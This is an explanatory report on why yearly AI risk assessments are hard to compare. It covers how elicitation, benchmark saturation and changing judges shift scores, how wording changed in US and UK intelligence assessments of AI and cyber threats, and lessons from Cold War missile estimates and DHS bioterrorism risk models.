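# Keeping recurring AI risk assessments comparable while capabilities change every year

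## What does it mean for two yearly AI risk assessments to be comparable?

A recurring assessment is a report on a threat or risk that its publisher issues repeatedly and that invites comparison between editions. Governments, research institutes and companies publish many such reports about artificial intelligence, and many readers look first for what has changed since the last edition. Two editions are comparable when differences between their figures reflect changes in the world rather than in the method of measurement.

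Recurring assessments come in six main kinds. Intelligence threat assessments, such as the yearly one from the US intelligence agencies, describe for lawmakers what hostile states and groups can do and what they seem to want. Biodefense reviews estimate the danger from natural and deliberate outbreaks and how well a country could cope. In scientific panel reports, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), experts weigh the published research. That report had advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Statistical indexes, of which Stanford University's AI Index is the best known, gather figures on AI from many sources. Evaluation suites are sets of tests that an organisation runs on each new AI model. Expert surveys collect researchers' forecasts and repeat the questions a year or more later.

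The Safety Report made a typical comparison in February 2026, when it listed developments since its first edition of January 2025. It reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could now reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Whether the length of task that agents can complete really tripled depends on whether the tasks stayed the same, who timed the programmers, and how hard the testers worked to get the best out of each model.

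### Capability, threat and risk

Most figures in AI assessments describe what a system can do, but readers often take them as measures of danger. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon (DHS, 2010) distinguishes capability from risk. It defines a capability as the "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective". A threat combines capability with intent, so a group that wants to do harm but lacks the means is an adversary but not yet a threat. Vulnerability is whatever leaves a target open to attack, and consequence is the effect of an event, such as deaths or financial losses. Risk is the potential for an unwanted outcome, and it depends on how likely and how bad that outcome would be.

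For deliberate attacks, the lexicon measures threat as the probability that someone attempts the attack and vulnerability as the probability that the attempt succeeds. A simple estimate then multiplies three things:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × consequence

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted this way of splitting risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. But multiplying the three factors is a simplification. Attackers choose targets partly for the damage they expect to do, so the factors can depend on one another.

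Risk can fall even as AI models become more capable. Suppose a hospital network faces a 10% chance of an AI-assisted attack this year, a 20% chance that an attack would succeed, and a loss of $50 million if it did. The expected loss is $1 million. Next year, better models double the chance of an attack, but the network has used the same models to find and repair its weak points, which cuts the chance of success to 5%. The expected loss falls to $500,000. Risk can also rise without any gain in capability, for example when a developer releases an existing model free to everyone.

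For hazards without an attacker, such as an AI system that malfunctions, DHS replaces the chance of an attempt with the chance that the hazard occurs. Comparisons also need to account for exposure. In the lexicon's example, car accidents fall from 800 to 100 in a year while trips fall from 100,000 to 10,000, so the share of trips that end in an accident rises from 0.8% to 1%.

AI assessments rely heavily on capability, mostly because evaluators can measure it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call direct estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, using risk estimates to help set them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that developers have little guidance on how to use test results in a wider model of risk. The danger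 posed by a given capability also changes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers expect capability thresholds to move over time because society adapts to more capable AI. A capability trend is therefore one input to a risk trend, and an assessor still has to find out how intent, defences and exposure have changed.

### What can move a figure between editions

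A capability indicator is a measured quantity that serves as a sign of what AI systems can do. The usual one is a score on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators give to many models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and its scores no longer distinguish them. Testers usually run the model in a scaffold, software that supplies tools such as a web browser and manages the model's steps. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance, including the choice of scaffold, prompts, number of attempts and computing time. It matters because models that fail a task without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts.

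Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score as

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, p is the testing protocol, r is the computing budget, j is the judge who marks the answers, and ε is random error. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. Readers of a trend want to know about θ, but a change in any other term also changes Y.

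Suppose an institute reports that AI models solved 40% as many hacking tasks as human testers did in one yearly assessment, and 55% as many in the next. There are at least seven possible explanations for that rise.

| What moved | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The world | Developers released models that are better at hacking. |
| The test | The institute swapped twenty old tasks for new ones that happen to suit AI models. |
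| The definition | Finding a security flaw now counts as solving the task; before, the model also had to exploit it. |
| The baseline | The new human testers had less experience and solved fewer tasks. |
| The sample of models | The institute dropped the small, cheap models that had pulled the average down. |
| The elicitation effort | Each model got ten attempts instead of one. |
| The assessor | A new marker accepted partial answers that the old one had rejected. |

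These effects can be as large as the changes that assessments try to detect. Elicitation is one example. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the same model's score on a hard mathematics test rises from 25.3% to 65.6% as its developers raise the setting for how long it reasons. An assessor who ran last year's model at the low setting and this year's at the high one could report 40 points of progress even if the two models were equally capable.

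Effort also varies within one set of results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others, so it treats its results as lower bounds. However, how much scaffolds affect scores depends on what the test measures. The same paper cites a large controlled study by Gringras in which scaffolds made little difference to safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

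A change in assessors can also shift the scores. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. In May a stricter reviewer joined and took over roughly half the scoring. His marks were 0.79 standard deviations below his colleague's on the same batches, enough to lower the average by about 0.4, and the raw trend flattened. Because both reviewers had scored the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the gap and remove it, and they found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. Without that overlap, the firm could have concluded that its repairs to the agent weren't working.

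A test can change without anyone editing it. *xbench* (2025), which describes a set of tests for AI agents, points out that a task on the live web gives different results at different times because the websites change. Samples can also be lopsided from the start. In Costa's record of 62 AI systems, all 26 with a METR measurement are closed, meaning their developers keep the model weights private. A trend line through those points leaves out all 35 open-weight systems. Definitions can change too. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues state this in a note, but a reader who missed it might think bias was left out because it had become less of a problem.

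### Same direction, same ranking, same unit

Comparability comes in three strengths, and many decisions don't need the strongest.

If two editions share the *same direction*, a reader can trust that when a figure rises or falls, what it measures did too. If they share the *same ranking*, the reader can also put models or risks from both editions in one order and say, for instance, that this year's third-best model beats last year's best. If they share the *same unit of change*, a five-point rise means as much in the new edition as in the old, so the reader can compare how fast things changed.

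A ranking within a single edition is a much weaker form of comparison. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* describes a biological agent's relative risk as its share of the total risk, where each agent's risk is its probability of use times its expected consequences. In an example from the DHS lexicon, three agents with expected deaths of 10,000, 7,000 and 3,000 have shares of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. If all three death tolls were ten times higher in the next edition, the shares would stay the same, and a reader comparing them would see no change.

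People voting on chatbots became harder to satisfy, but their ranking of the models held steady. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and either pick one, call a tie or reject both as bad. Among fourteen pairs of unchanged models that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Across the whole site, a typical model of August 2024 would have beaten a typical one of May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Using that share as a yearly measure of quality would therefore have missed fifteen months of rapid progress.

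A new version of a test can also change the unit of measurement while ranking systems in the same order. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an older and a newer version of its test. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new, so a doubling every six months on the old version would be a doubling every five months on the new one. The estimate is based on only seven systems, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true difference between the versions could be almost zero or about twice the estimate.

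How comparable two assessments need to be depends on who is using them. A regulator deciding whether to tighten a testing rule often needs to know only whether risk has risen, as long as the rise is clearly larger than the noise. An official with money to examine two risks out of ten needs a ranking, and so does a company choosing which of its models to test hardest. A forecaster predicting when models will cross a threshold needs a stable unit, because the forecast divides the remaining distance by the rate of change. Some rules also need a stable unit, such as Koessler and colleagues' example of a limit under which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit means little if one percentage point in one edition equals two in the next.

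Whether a model has *already* crossed a threshold is a question about a level, and answering it mainly requires a fixed definition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds so specific that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, called in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) for risk assessments that are reproducible and repeated at regular intervals. Both demands are sensible, but meeting them doesn't make assessments comparable across years, because two teams can reproduce each other's 2026 figure without knowing how it relates to the 2025 figure.

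### Frozen measures and broken series

Using the same tasks, budget and marking rules every year keeps the unit constant. This works well for a subject that changes slowly, but in AI, fixed measures quickly become outdated, most visibly through saturation.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard it is to tell the top models apart on 60 language-model benchmarks. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. On a test of 10,000 questions where the top five models score between 93% and 95%, it comes to about 0.70, just inside the band labelled "high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that band or the one above it. The exact count depends on how much credit the index gives large tests.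 Under other choices, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same band, although their order hardly changes. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to make the top models easier to tell apart, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

A saturated benchmark can't show even the direction of change, because models can keep improving while their scores stay the same. Evaluators sometimes keep using such benchmarks anyway. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a popular test of toxic language could no longer distinguish between versions of OpenAI's GPT by 2023 but remained in wide use beyond 2024. Tests of factual knowledge degrade for a different reason, which is that their answer keys go out of date as the facts change.

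A less obvious problem is a fixed budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which comes largely from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with ten to a thousand times the usual token budget. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A test that keeps the budget at an old, low level can therefore understate each generation by more than the one before, which makes the trend look too flat even though the method hasn't changed. The paper recommends comparing generations over a wide range of budgets, with each model tested at the same ones.

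Each time assessors revise their tests, they risk a break in series, a change of method after which new figures can't be compared directly with old ones. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains why the Safety Report began issuing updates between editions. These updates keep readers current, but they don't avoid the risk, because each one is another occasion for the method to change.

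Two methods can make the choice less stark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) statistically links many short-lived benchmarks on one scale. A simpler method, suggested by the Chatbot Arena votes, is to keep a few old models in circulation and have people judge them again alongside the new ones. Chen and colleagues used the votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average apparent decline of an unchanged model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

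## How do intelligence agencies say what has changed since the last threat assessment?

The best-known recurring threat assessment comes from the US intelligence agencies, which Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires to report to Congress every year on worldwide threats. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies' work, publishes an unclassified version called the Annual Threat Assessment. The office's National Intelligence Council prepares it with analysts from across the agencies. The council also offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, so the public text contains only part of what the agencies tell the government.

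The periods covered by ODNI's threat assessments vary slightly between editions. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) covered threats "during the next year". The 2024 edition changed this to "primarily during the next year", which leaves room for slower dangers, and later editions keep that wording. The cut-off dates for new information were 18 January 2023, 22 January 2024, 18 March 2025 and 14 March 2026, so the 2025 edition had almost fourteen months of events to cover, while the 2024 and 2026 editions had about twelve.

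### AI in four editions

AI was one of several topics in the opening sentence of a general technology section in the 2023 assessment, and by 2026 it had its own section. The table shows the main AI passages from 2023 and 2024 beside those in ODNI (2025) and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

| Edition | Place | Length | Main claims | Standard probability words |
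|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Developments in Technology", among other transnational issues | One mention of AI by name and one of machine learning | New technologies are spreading faster than companies and governments can set norms; combining them may bring surprises | "Likely", about emerging technologies in general |
| 2024 | "Disruptive Technology", among transnational issues | About 200 words | AI could lead to rampant deepfakes, computer viruses and new chemical weapons; China leads in surveillance technology | None about AI alone; "likely" and "probably" about emerging technologies in general |
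| 2025 | "Technology", within the chapter on China | About 115 words | China wants to overtake the US in AI by 2030; its military plans to use language models for deception | "Almost certainly", "probably" |
| 2026 | "AI", within "Technological Challenges" | About 370 words | Armed forces already use AI in choosing targets; humans must keep control; China aims to lead by 2030 | None |

The agencies don't explain in any of these passages how their view of AI has changed since the previous edition. Readers have to compare the wording themselves, and a change in wording is an unreliable sign of a change in judgment. In 2025 ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" has a strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In 2026 it stated the same goal and date as fact. This could mean that the agencies had become more certain, or only that an editor had removed the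 qualifier.

Unchanged wording is just as hard to interpret. The 2024 and 2025 editions use the same sentence to say that Chinese firms lead the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. Analysts may have looked again and reached the same conclusion, or someone may have copied the previous year's text. The 2026 AI section omits the sentence without indicating whether Chinese firms have lost their lead. ODNI also warned in 2024 that AI could lead to new chemical weapons, but neither of the later AI passages mentions them. The agencies may now consider the danger smaller, or they may have cut the warning to save space.

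Readers also can't tell how much a risk has changed from the length of the passage about it. The main AI passage shrank by almost half in 2025 and then more than tripled in 2026, and the risk itself can't have followed that pattern.

The 2026 section contains no estimative language, the standard words such as "likely" that stand for stated ranges of probability. For example, ODNI's analysts wrote that AI's impact on all industries "will increase during the coming years", without giving a likelihood. They used such words freely elsewhere in the document, including "probably", "likely" and "almost certainly" in the short section on migration.

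The report's structure has also changed. In 2023 and 2024, ODNI warned readers that the order of topics didn't necessarily show their importance. It dropped that warning from the next two editions. ODNI's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) was organised by actor, with criminals and terrorists first and hostile states after them. Technology had no chapter, so the main AI passage went under China, and dangers from AI that don't involve a hostile state had no obvious place. The 2026 edition has three main parts: the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors", which covers topics from space to regional conflicts. The Director said in a spoken statement presenting the 2026 edition (ODNI, 2026) that its structure follows the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy.

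Some commentators treated the new arrangement as evidence that the world had changed. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026) compared three editions and concluded that AI had risen from a supporting capability to a central driver of power and risk. That is a fair description of the text, but AI's new position partly reflects a new table of contents, and the agencies were already warning in 2023 that AI and biotechnology were advancing faster than attempts to control them. The law firm Steptoe's *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025) was more cautious about the previous edition, calling it "notably different" from earlier ones, with a narrower scope and reordered priorities.

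Other commentators discussed the assessment's content. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, only set out the three categories and quoted the foreword's call to prioritise. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praised the technology section for connecting AI and quantum computing to the defence of critical infrastructure, but thought the report hedged on specific cyber operations already under way.

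The spoken statement and the written text from 2026 differ on what has changed with AI and cyberattacks. The Director told lawmakers that AI "will likely accelerate" threats in the cyber domain and described an extortion campaign from August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool. The written section on cyber threats includes neither the forecast nor the example.

### A rule that analysts should explain change

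Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), US intelligence analysts should state whether each major judgement is consistent with earlier published analysis, departs from it, or is the first on its topic, and make clear what new information or reasoning led them to it. This is one of nine "tradecraft" standards for sound analysis in the document, which is the current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203. The agencies introduced the directive in 2007 after Congress demanded better handling of uncertainty in 2004, following the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

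Recurrent products must note any change in judgement, but an exception lets them leave out confirmation that a judgement is unchanged. ODNI gives the example of daily crisis reports, where repeating "no change" every morning would waste everyone's time. If the exception also covers yearly reports, a judgement should still stand unless the report notes a change. Readers can't rely on this in the AI passages, because claims appear and disappear without comment. A missing claim might be unchanged, no longer important or left out for lack of space.

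Elsewhere in the same reports, the agencies show that they can explain a change. In 2024 ODNI reported that the CIA remained unable to determine the precise origin of COVID-19. In 2025 ODNI reported that agencies had evaluated new information, reviewed old reporting and consulted technical experts, which led the CIA to judge a research-related origin more likely than a natural one. This tells readers roughly why the CIA changed its view, but not which evidence mattered.

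The reports on "anomalous health incidents", the unexplained symptoms that US officials first reported in Cuba, show which way the agencies' judgement moved and part of the reason. In 2023 the agencies thought it "unlikely" that a foreign actor was running a sustained worldwide campaign. In 2024 most of them thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible for the reported incidents. They added that later medical and technical analysis hadn't supported important assumptions about the early cases. The two judgements are about slightly different things, so the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" doesn't measure a change in one probability.

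Intelligence agencies can report change most easily when another organization already keeps a count. ODNI reported that encounters with migrants at the US–Mexico border fell 14% from 2023 to 2024, and a year later it reported a further 79% fall in 2025. If border officials counted the same way throughout, readers can combine these figures to find that encounters in 2025 were about 18% of their 2023 level (0.86 × 0.21 ≈ 0.18). The passages on AI contain nothing that readers could combine this way.

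### What "likely" means, and to whom

The US directive also assigns standard words to seven bands of probability. British analysts use a similar scale called the probability yardstick. It belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that leads on professional standards for the UK's assessment staff.

| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
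| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

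Unlike the American probability bands, the British ones have gaps between them, so no British term covers a probability of 77%. ODNI forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because probability is how likely the event is, while confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that something is unlikely.

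Each of these terms covers such a wide range that comparing the words alone reveals only some changes in probability. Under the US scale, the chance of an event could rise from 56% to 79% and still be "likely", while a rise from 79% to 81% would change the term to "very likely".

Readers also interpret the words differently. In 1951 a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

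Defining probability words helps only if readers adopt the definitions. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for anything above 90%. Researchers asked 347 Americans about the phrase and found that its lower limit was 65% or 75%, depending on how they drew the boundary. The obvious remedy is to print the number beside the word. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines as early as January 1976.

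Analysts may not follow the scale closely either. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, although words such as "likely" were common. The writer also thinks the bands are too fine for predictions of human behaviour. This is one person's recollection, but if it's typical, even the analysts may not have meant the same thing by "likely" from one edition to the next.

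### A test case: the NCSC on AI and cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) should have an easier task because it has repeatedly assessed the same question, how AI changes the cyber threat, and uses the same standard each time.

In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* looked two years ahead. It sorted attackers into three groups:

- highly capable states
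- other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime
- less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists

The NCSC rated the uplift, or gain in capability, that AI would give each group in five activities: scouting targets, tricking people into giving up access, building tools such as malware, moving between machines inside a network, and taking data out. From lowest to highest, the scale was "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". Only one of the fifteen ratings was "significant". It went to the least skilled group, for tricking people, and the NCSC noted that this uplift was from a low base.

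Two of the grid's fifteen ratings weren't on its scale. One was "no uplift", which readers can easily place below "minimal". The other was a "realistic possibility of uplift" in tools for the most capable states, which gives the likelihood of uplift instead of its size. The grid was still a good starting point for a series, because the NCSC could have filled in the same fifteen boxes in the next edition.

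NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, builds on the earlier assessment but drops its grid of ratings by attacker group and activity. The top and bottom groups are still recognizable in the text. Highly capable states are still best able to use AI in advanced operations, and novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists still gain "from a low base". The middle group is now covered in separate remarks about the commercial hacking industry, skilled criminals and "other cyber threat groups". Because the new assessment doesn't rate each activity, readers can't tell whether a "moderate uplift" in scouting targets became a larger one.

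The scope also changed. In 2024 the NCSC left out attacks on AI systems and the risks of building AI into other systems, but both were main themes in 2025. The NCSC also assumed in 2024 that there would be no significant breakthrough towards transformative AI, whereas its 2025 assessment includes a warning that "technical surprise is likely". Part of the later edition's greater concern therefore comes from its wider scope.

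Two NCSC assessments show how easily a reader could misinterpret a change in wording. In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, and in 2025 that it would "highly likely" increase the volume and impact of cyber intrusions. On the yardstick, that is a fall from at least 95% to at most 90%, although the 2025 assessment otherwise describes a more serious threat. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 sentence makes a narrower claim, since it adds that the increase will come from improved versions of existing methods rather than new ones. A sentence explaining the difference would have removed the doubt.

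Even so, one change in the NCSC's judgement is clear. In 2024 it thought AI would mainly help attackers deceive people, and that finding and exploiting software flaws would continue to rely on human expertise in the near term. In 2025 it thought the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted work on those flaws. Both editions name this activity, so readers can be fairly sure of the direction of the change, but they can't tell how large it was.

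RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a newer forecast from a 2026 speech by the NCSC's chief executive. The agency expects that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. The 2025 assessment made a similar forecast for 2027, that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. The newer forecast has a lower probability and a later date, but it describes a much more demanding event, since it requires exploitation at scale across critical national infrastructure and not just an improvement in attackers' abilities.

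The forecast horizon has moved with each publication, from about 2025 to 2027 and then 2028. This keeps the assessments useful to people planning ahead, but no two forecast the same period. The NCSC also hasn't used later editions to check the forecasts in earlier ones. In 2024 it wrote that more frequent, complex and damaging cyber operations would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. The 2025 assessment doesn't cover that indicator, which would have required consistent incident counts. It does include a checkable forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely" to arrive by 2027.

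### Scoring old forecasts: Soviet missiles

Cold War estimates of Soviet nuclear forces had a steadier format, which made it possible to compare them from year to year. From the late 1950s, US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Soviet long-range attack forces almost every year, in a series numbered 11-8. In 1974 they combined it with the series on Soviet strategic defences as NIE 11-3/8. The estimates covered the same things each year: how many missile launchers, submarines and bombers the Soviet Union had, and how many it would have several years later, usually given as a range.

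In June 1961 the main estimate put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September the agencies cut this to between 10 and 25. American satellites had photographed more of the country, and the analysts said openly that new information had caused the sharp reduction. Without that explanation, anyone who plotted the two figures would have seen rapid disarmament, though the Soviet Union hadn't dismantled anything.

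Outsiders could check the forecasts because they gave numbers and dates. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter did so in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. He took 51 forecasts from the yearly statements that US defence secretaries had made to Congress since the early 1960s, which drew on the intelligence estimates, and compared them with what the Soviet Union eventually deployed. In 42 cases, the Soviet Union deployed more than the highest figure in the forecast. The high end of the forecast range reached the real number in the other nine cases, the midpoint exceeded it in two, and the low end never exceeded it. Many people at the time believed instead that US officials habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and so drove the arms race.

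If the midpoints had been as likely to be too high as too low, about 25 of the 51 should have been too high. The forecasts weren't independent, since a mistake about one missile programme would affect several years' figures. They also began after the false alarm of 1961, so they left out the best-known American overestimate. But only two midpoints were too high, far fewer than 25, so Wohlstetter's result is still strong evidence of bias in that period.

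The bias later reversed. Wohlstetter's criticism helped bring about the "Team B" exercise of 1976, in which outside experts wrote a rival and more alarming estimate. In 1989 a CIA review of the estimates made between 1974 and 1986 found that they had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. People found both errors by comparing old forecasts with later counts, and could not have seen either in a single edition.

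AI assessments rarely offer such a clear target. Agencies can use satellites to find missile silos, but not to count the criminals who have learned to write malware with a chatbot. In the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, ODNI expects the number of missiles that threaten the US homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, which can be checked when that year comes. The closest equivalent in the AI section is China's aim to be the global leader by 2030, which the agencies could check only after defining "leader".

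### Is consistency the job of a threat assessment?

Making threat assessments easier to compare from year to year could conflict with their purpose, which is to warn and to set priorities. The foreword to the 2026 edition uses the term "strategic warning" and cautions against treating every problem as equally important. A report that gave the same space to the same topics each year would make new dangers harder to notice. Consistency can also make analysts reluctant to change their judgements, which is why the US directive instructs them not to let previous judgements constrain them unduly. Explaining a change in public may also reveal a secret source.

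These are good reasons not to turn the Annual Threat Assessment into a statistical index, but weaker reasons for leaving changes unexplained. Warning is largely about change, and in that same foreword ODNI describes the role of intelligence as giving early warnings and "indicators of changes to adversary intent and capabilities". A lawmaker deciding whether to move money towards AI needs to know whether the AI section grew because the danger grew or because the editors adopted a new outline. Even when the reason for a change is secret, the agencies can disclose that their judgement changed.

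Editors could still rearrange the chapters every year if they kept a short annex that lists last year's major judgements, marks each one as kept, changed or dropped, and gives a reason where they can. The entries can be brief. The 2025 threat assessment covered the CIA's changed view of COVID-19 in two sentences.

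## What have repeated biodefense reviews shown about tracking a threat over time?

Intelligence agencies describe most threats in words, but since 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to quantify the threat of a biological attack. Other biodefense reviews measure preparedness, meaning how well a country could prevent an outbreak or cope with one. Preparedness has proved easier to track from one edition to the next, mostly because there are public records of laws, laboratories and emergency plans. Terrorists hide their plans and can change them after seeing what defenders have done.

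### How DHS put a number on bioterrorism

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. DHS hired the research contractor Battelle and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by how many deaths terrorists might cause with them. Twenty-seven were natural pathogens, and the other was an anthrax bacterium engineered to resist several drugs.

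DHS borrowed the method from nuclear safety. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident with an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way, and they give each branch a probability. At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment and reported in 2008. One chapter, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, sets out the DHS tree in 17 stages, followed by an estimate of the consequences. In outline, an attack goes through five steps:

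1. A terrorist group decides to attack and chooses one of eight kinds of target.
2. It chooses an agent and a way of spreading it.
3. It acquires the agent, produces enough of it and transports it, unless the authorities intervene.
4. It releases the agent and may be able to attack again. The authorities may or may not detect the release.
5. Separate models estimate how many people the attack would kill, allowing for the emergency response.

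Experts supplied the probabilities, which could depend on what had happened at earlier stages. One complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. The risk from an agent is then a sum over all its scenarios:

risk from an agent = Σ P(scenario) × expected deaths in that scenario

One agent had 1,184 scenarios and another had 192,928. According to the committee, a typical scenario might have a probability of about one in ten billion and kill tens of thousands of people. Because the experts were unsure of their probabilities, DHS ran each agent's tree 500 times with different values.

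### Probabilities for an adversary who reacts

The committee's main objection was that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. A terrorist group that sees one target protected can choose another, whereas strengthening one reactor valve doesn't make the valve next to it more likely to fail.

An invented example shows how this could distort a trend. Suppose a group is equally likely to attack either of two railway stations, and an attack on either has a 20% chance of success and would kill 1,000 people. Each attempt then causes 200 expected deaths. New defences at one station cut the chance of success there to 2%. If the analysts still assume a 50:50 choice of target, their estimate falls to 110 expected deaths (0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000). But if the group notices the defences and attacks the other station, expected deaths stay at 200. The next edition would then show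 the risk almost halving when it hadn't changed.

The committee pointed out a similar problem with new scientific knowledge. If researchers discovered that an agent was far more effective than anyone had thought, the terrorists in the DHS model would be no more likely to choose it.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written entirely by committee members, compares the method with a hypothetical assessment made before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as a weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a tiny risk. This argument is weaker than the one about terrorists reacting to defences, because most imaginable attacks never happen and a low probability for any one of them can be correct. An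 event tree is meant to add up many such scenarios.

The committee wanted the model to calculate the terrorists' choices instead of taking them as inputs. In a game-theoretic model, for example, analysts specify what the terrorists want and the model finds the attack that would serve them best. The committee accepted that this gives a conservative estimate of risk and doesn't predict what terrorists will do. Experts still have to judge what terrorists want, and that judgement can change between editions.

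The reviewers also found a mathematical error. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the group continues until the authorities stop it, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − λ). When λ is 0.9, a value the committee picked for illustration, the correct answer is 10. The formula in the 2006 assessment gives 1.25, and a replacement that Battelle offered later gives 91. DHS multiplied the consequences by this number, so switching from the first wrong formula to the second would have raised the estimate about 73-fold even if the threat had not changed.

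### Could anyone compare the later rounds with the first?

DHS issued two more rounds, in 2008 and 2010. The reviewers saw only plans for the 2008 round before they finished, but Parnell and colleagues later wrote that its refinements wouldn't have changed the review's findings. In reply to the review, DHS promised to use all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future rounds.

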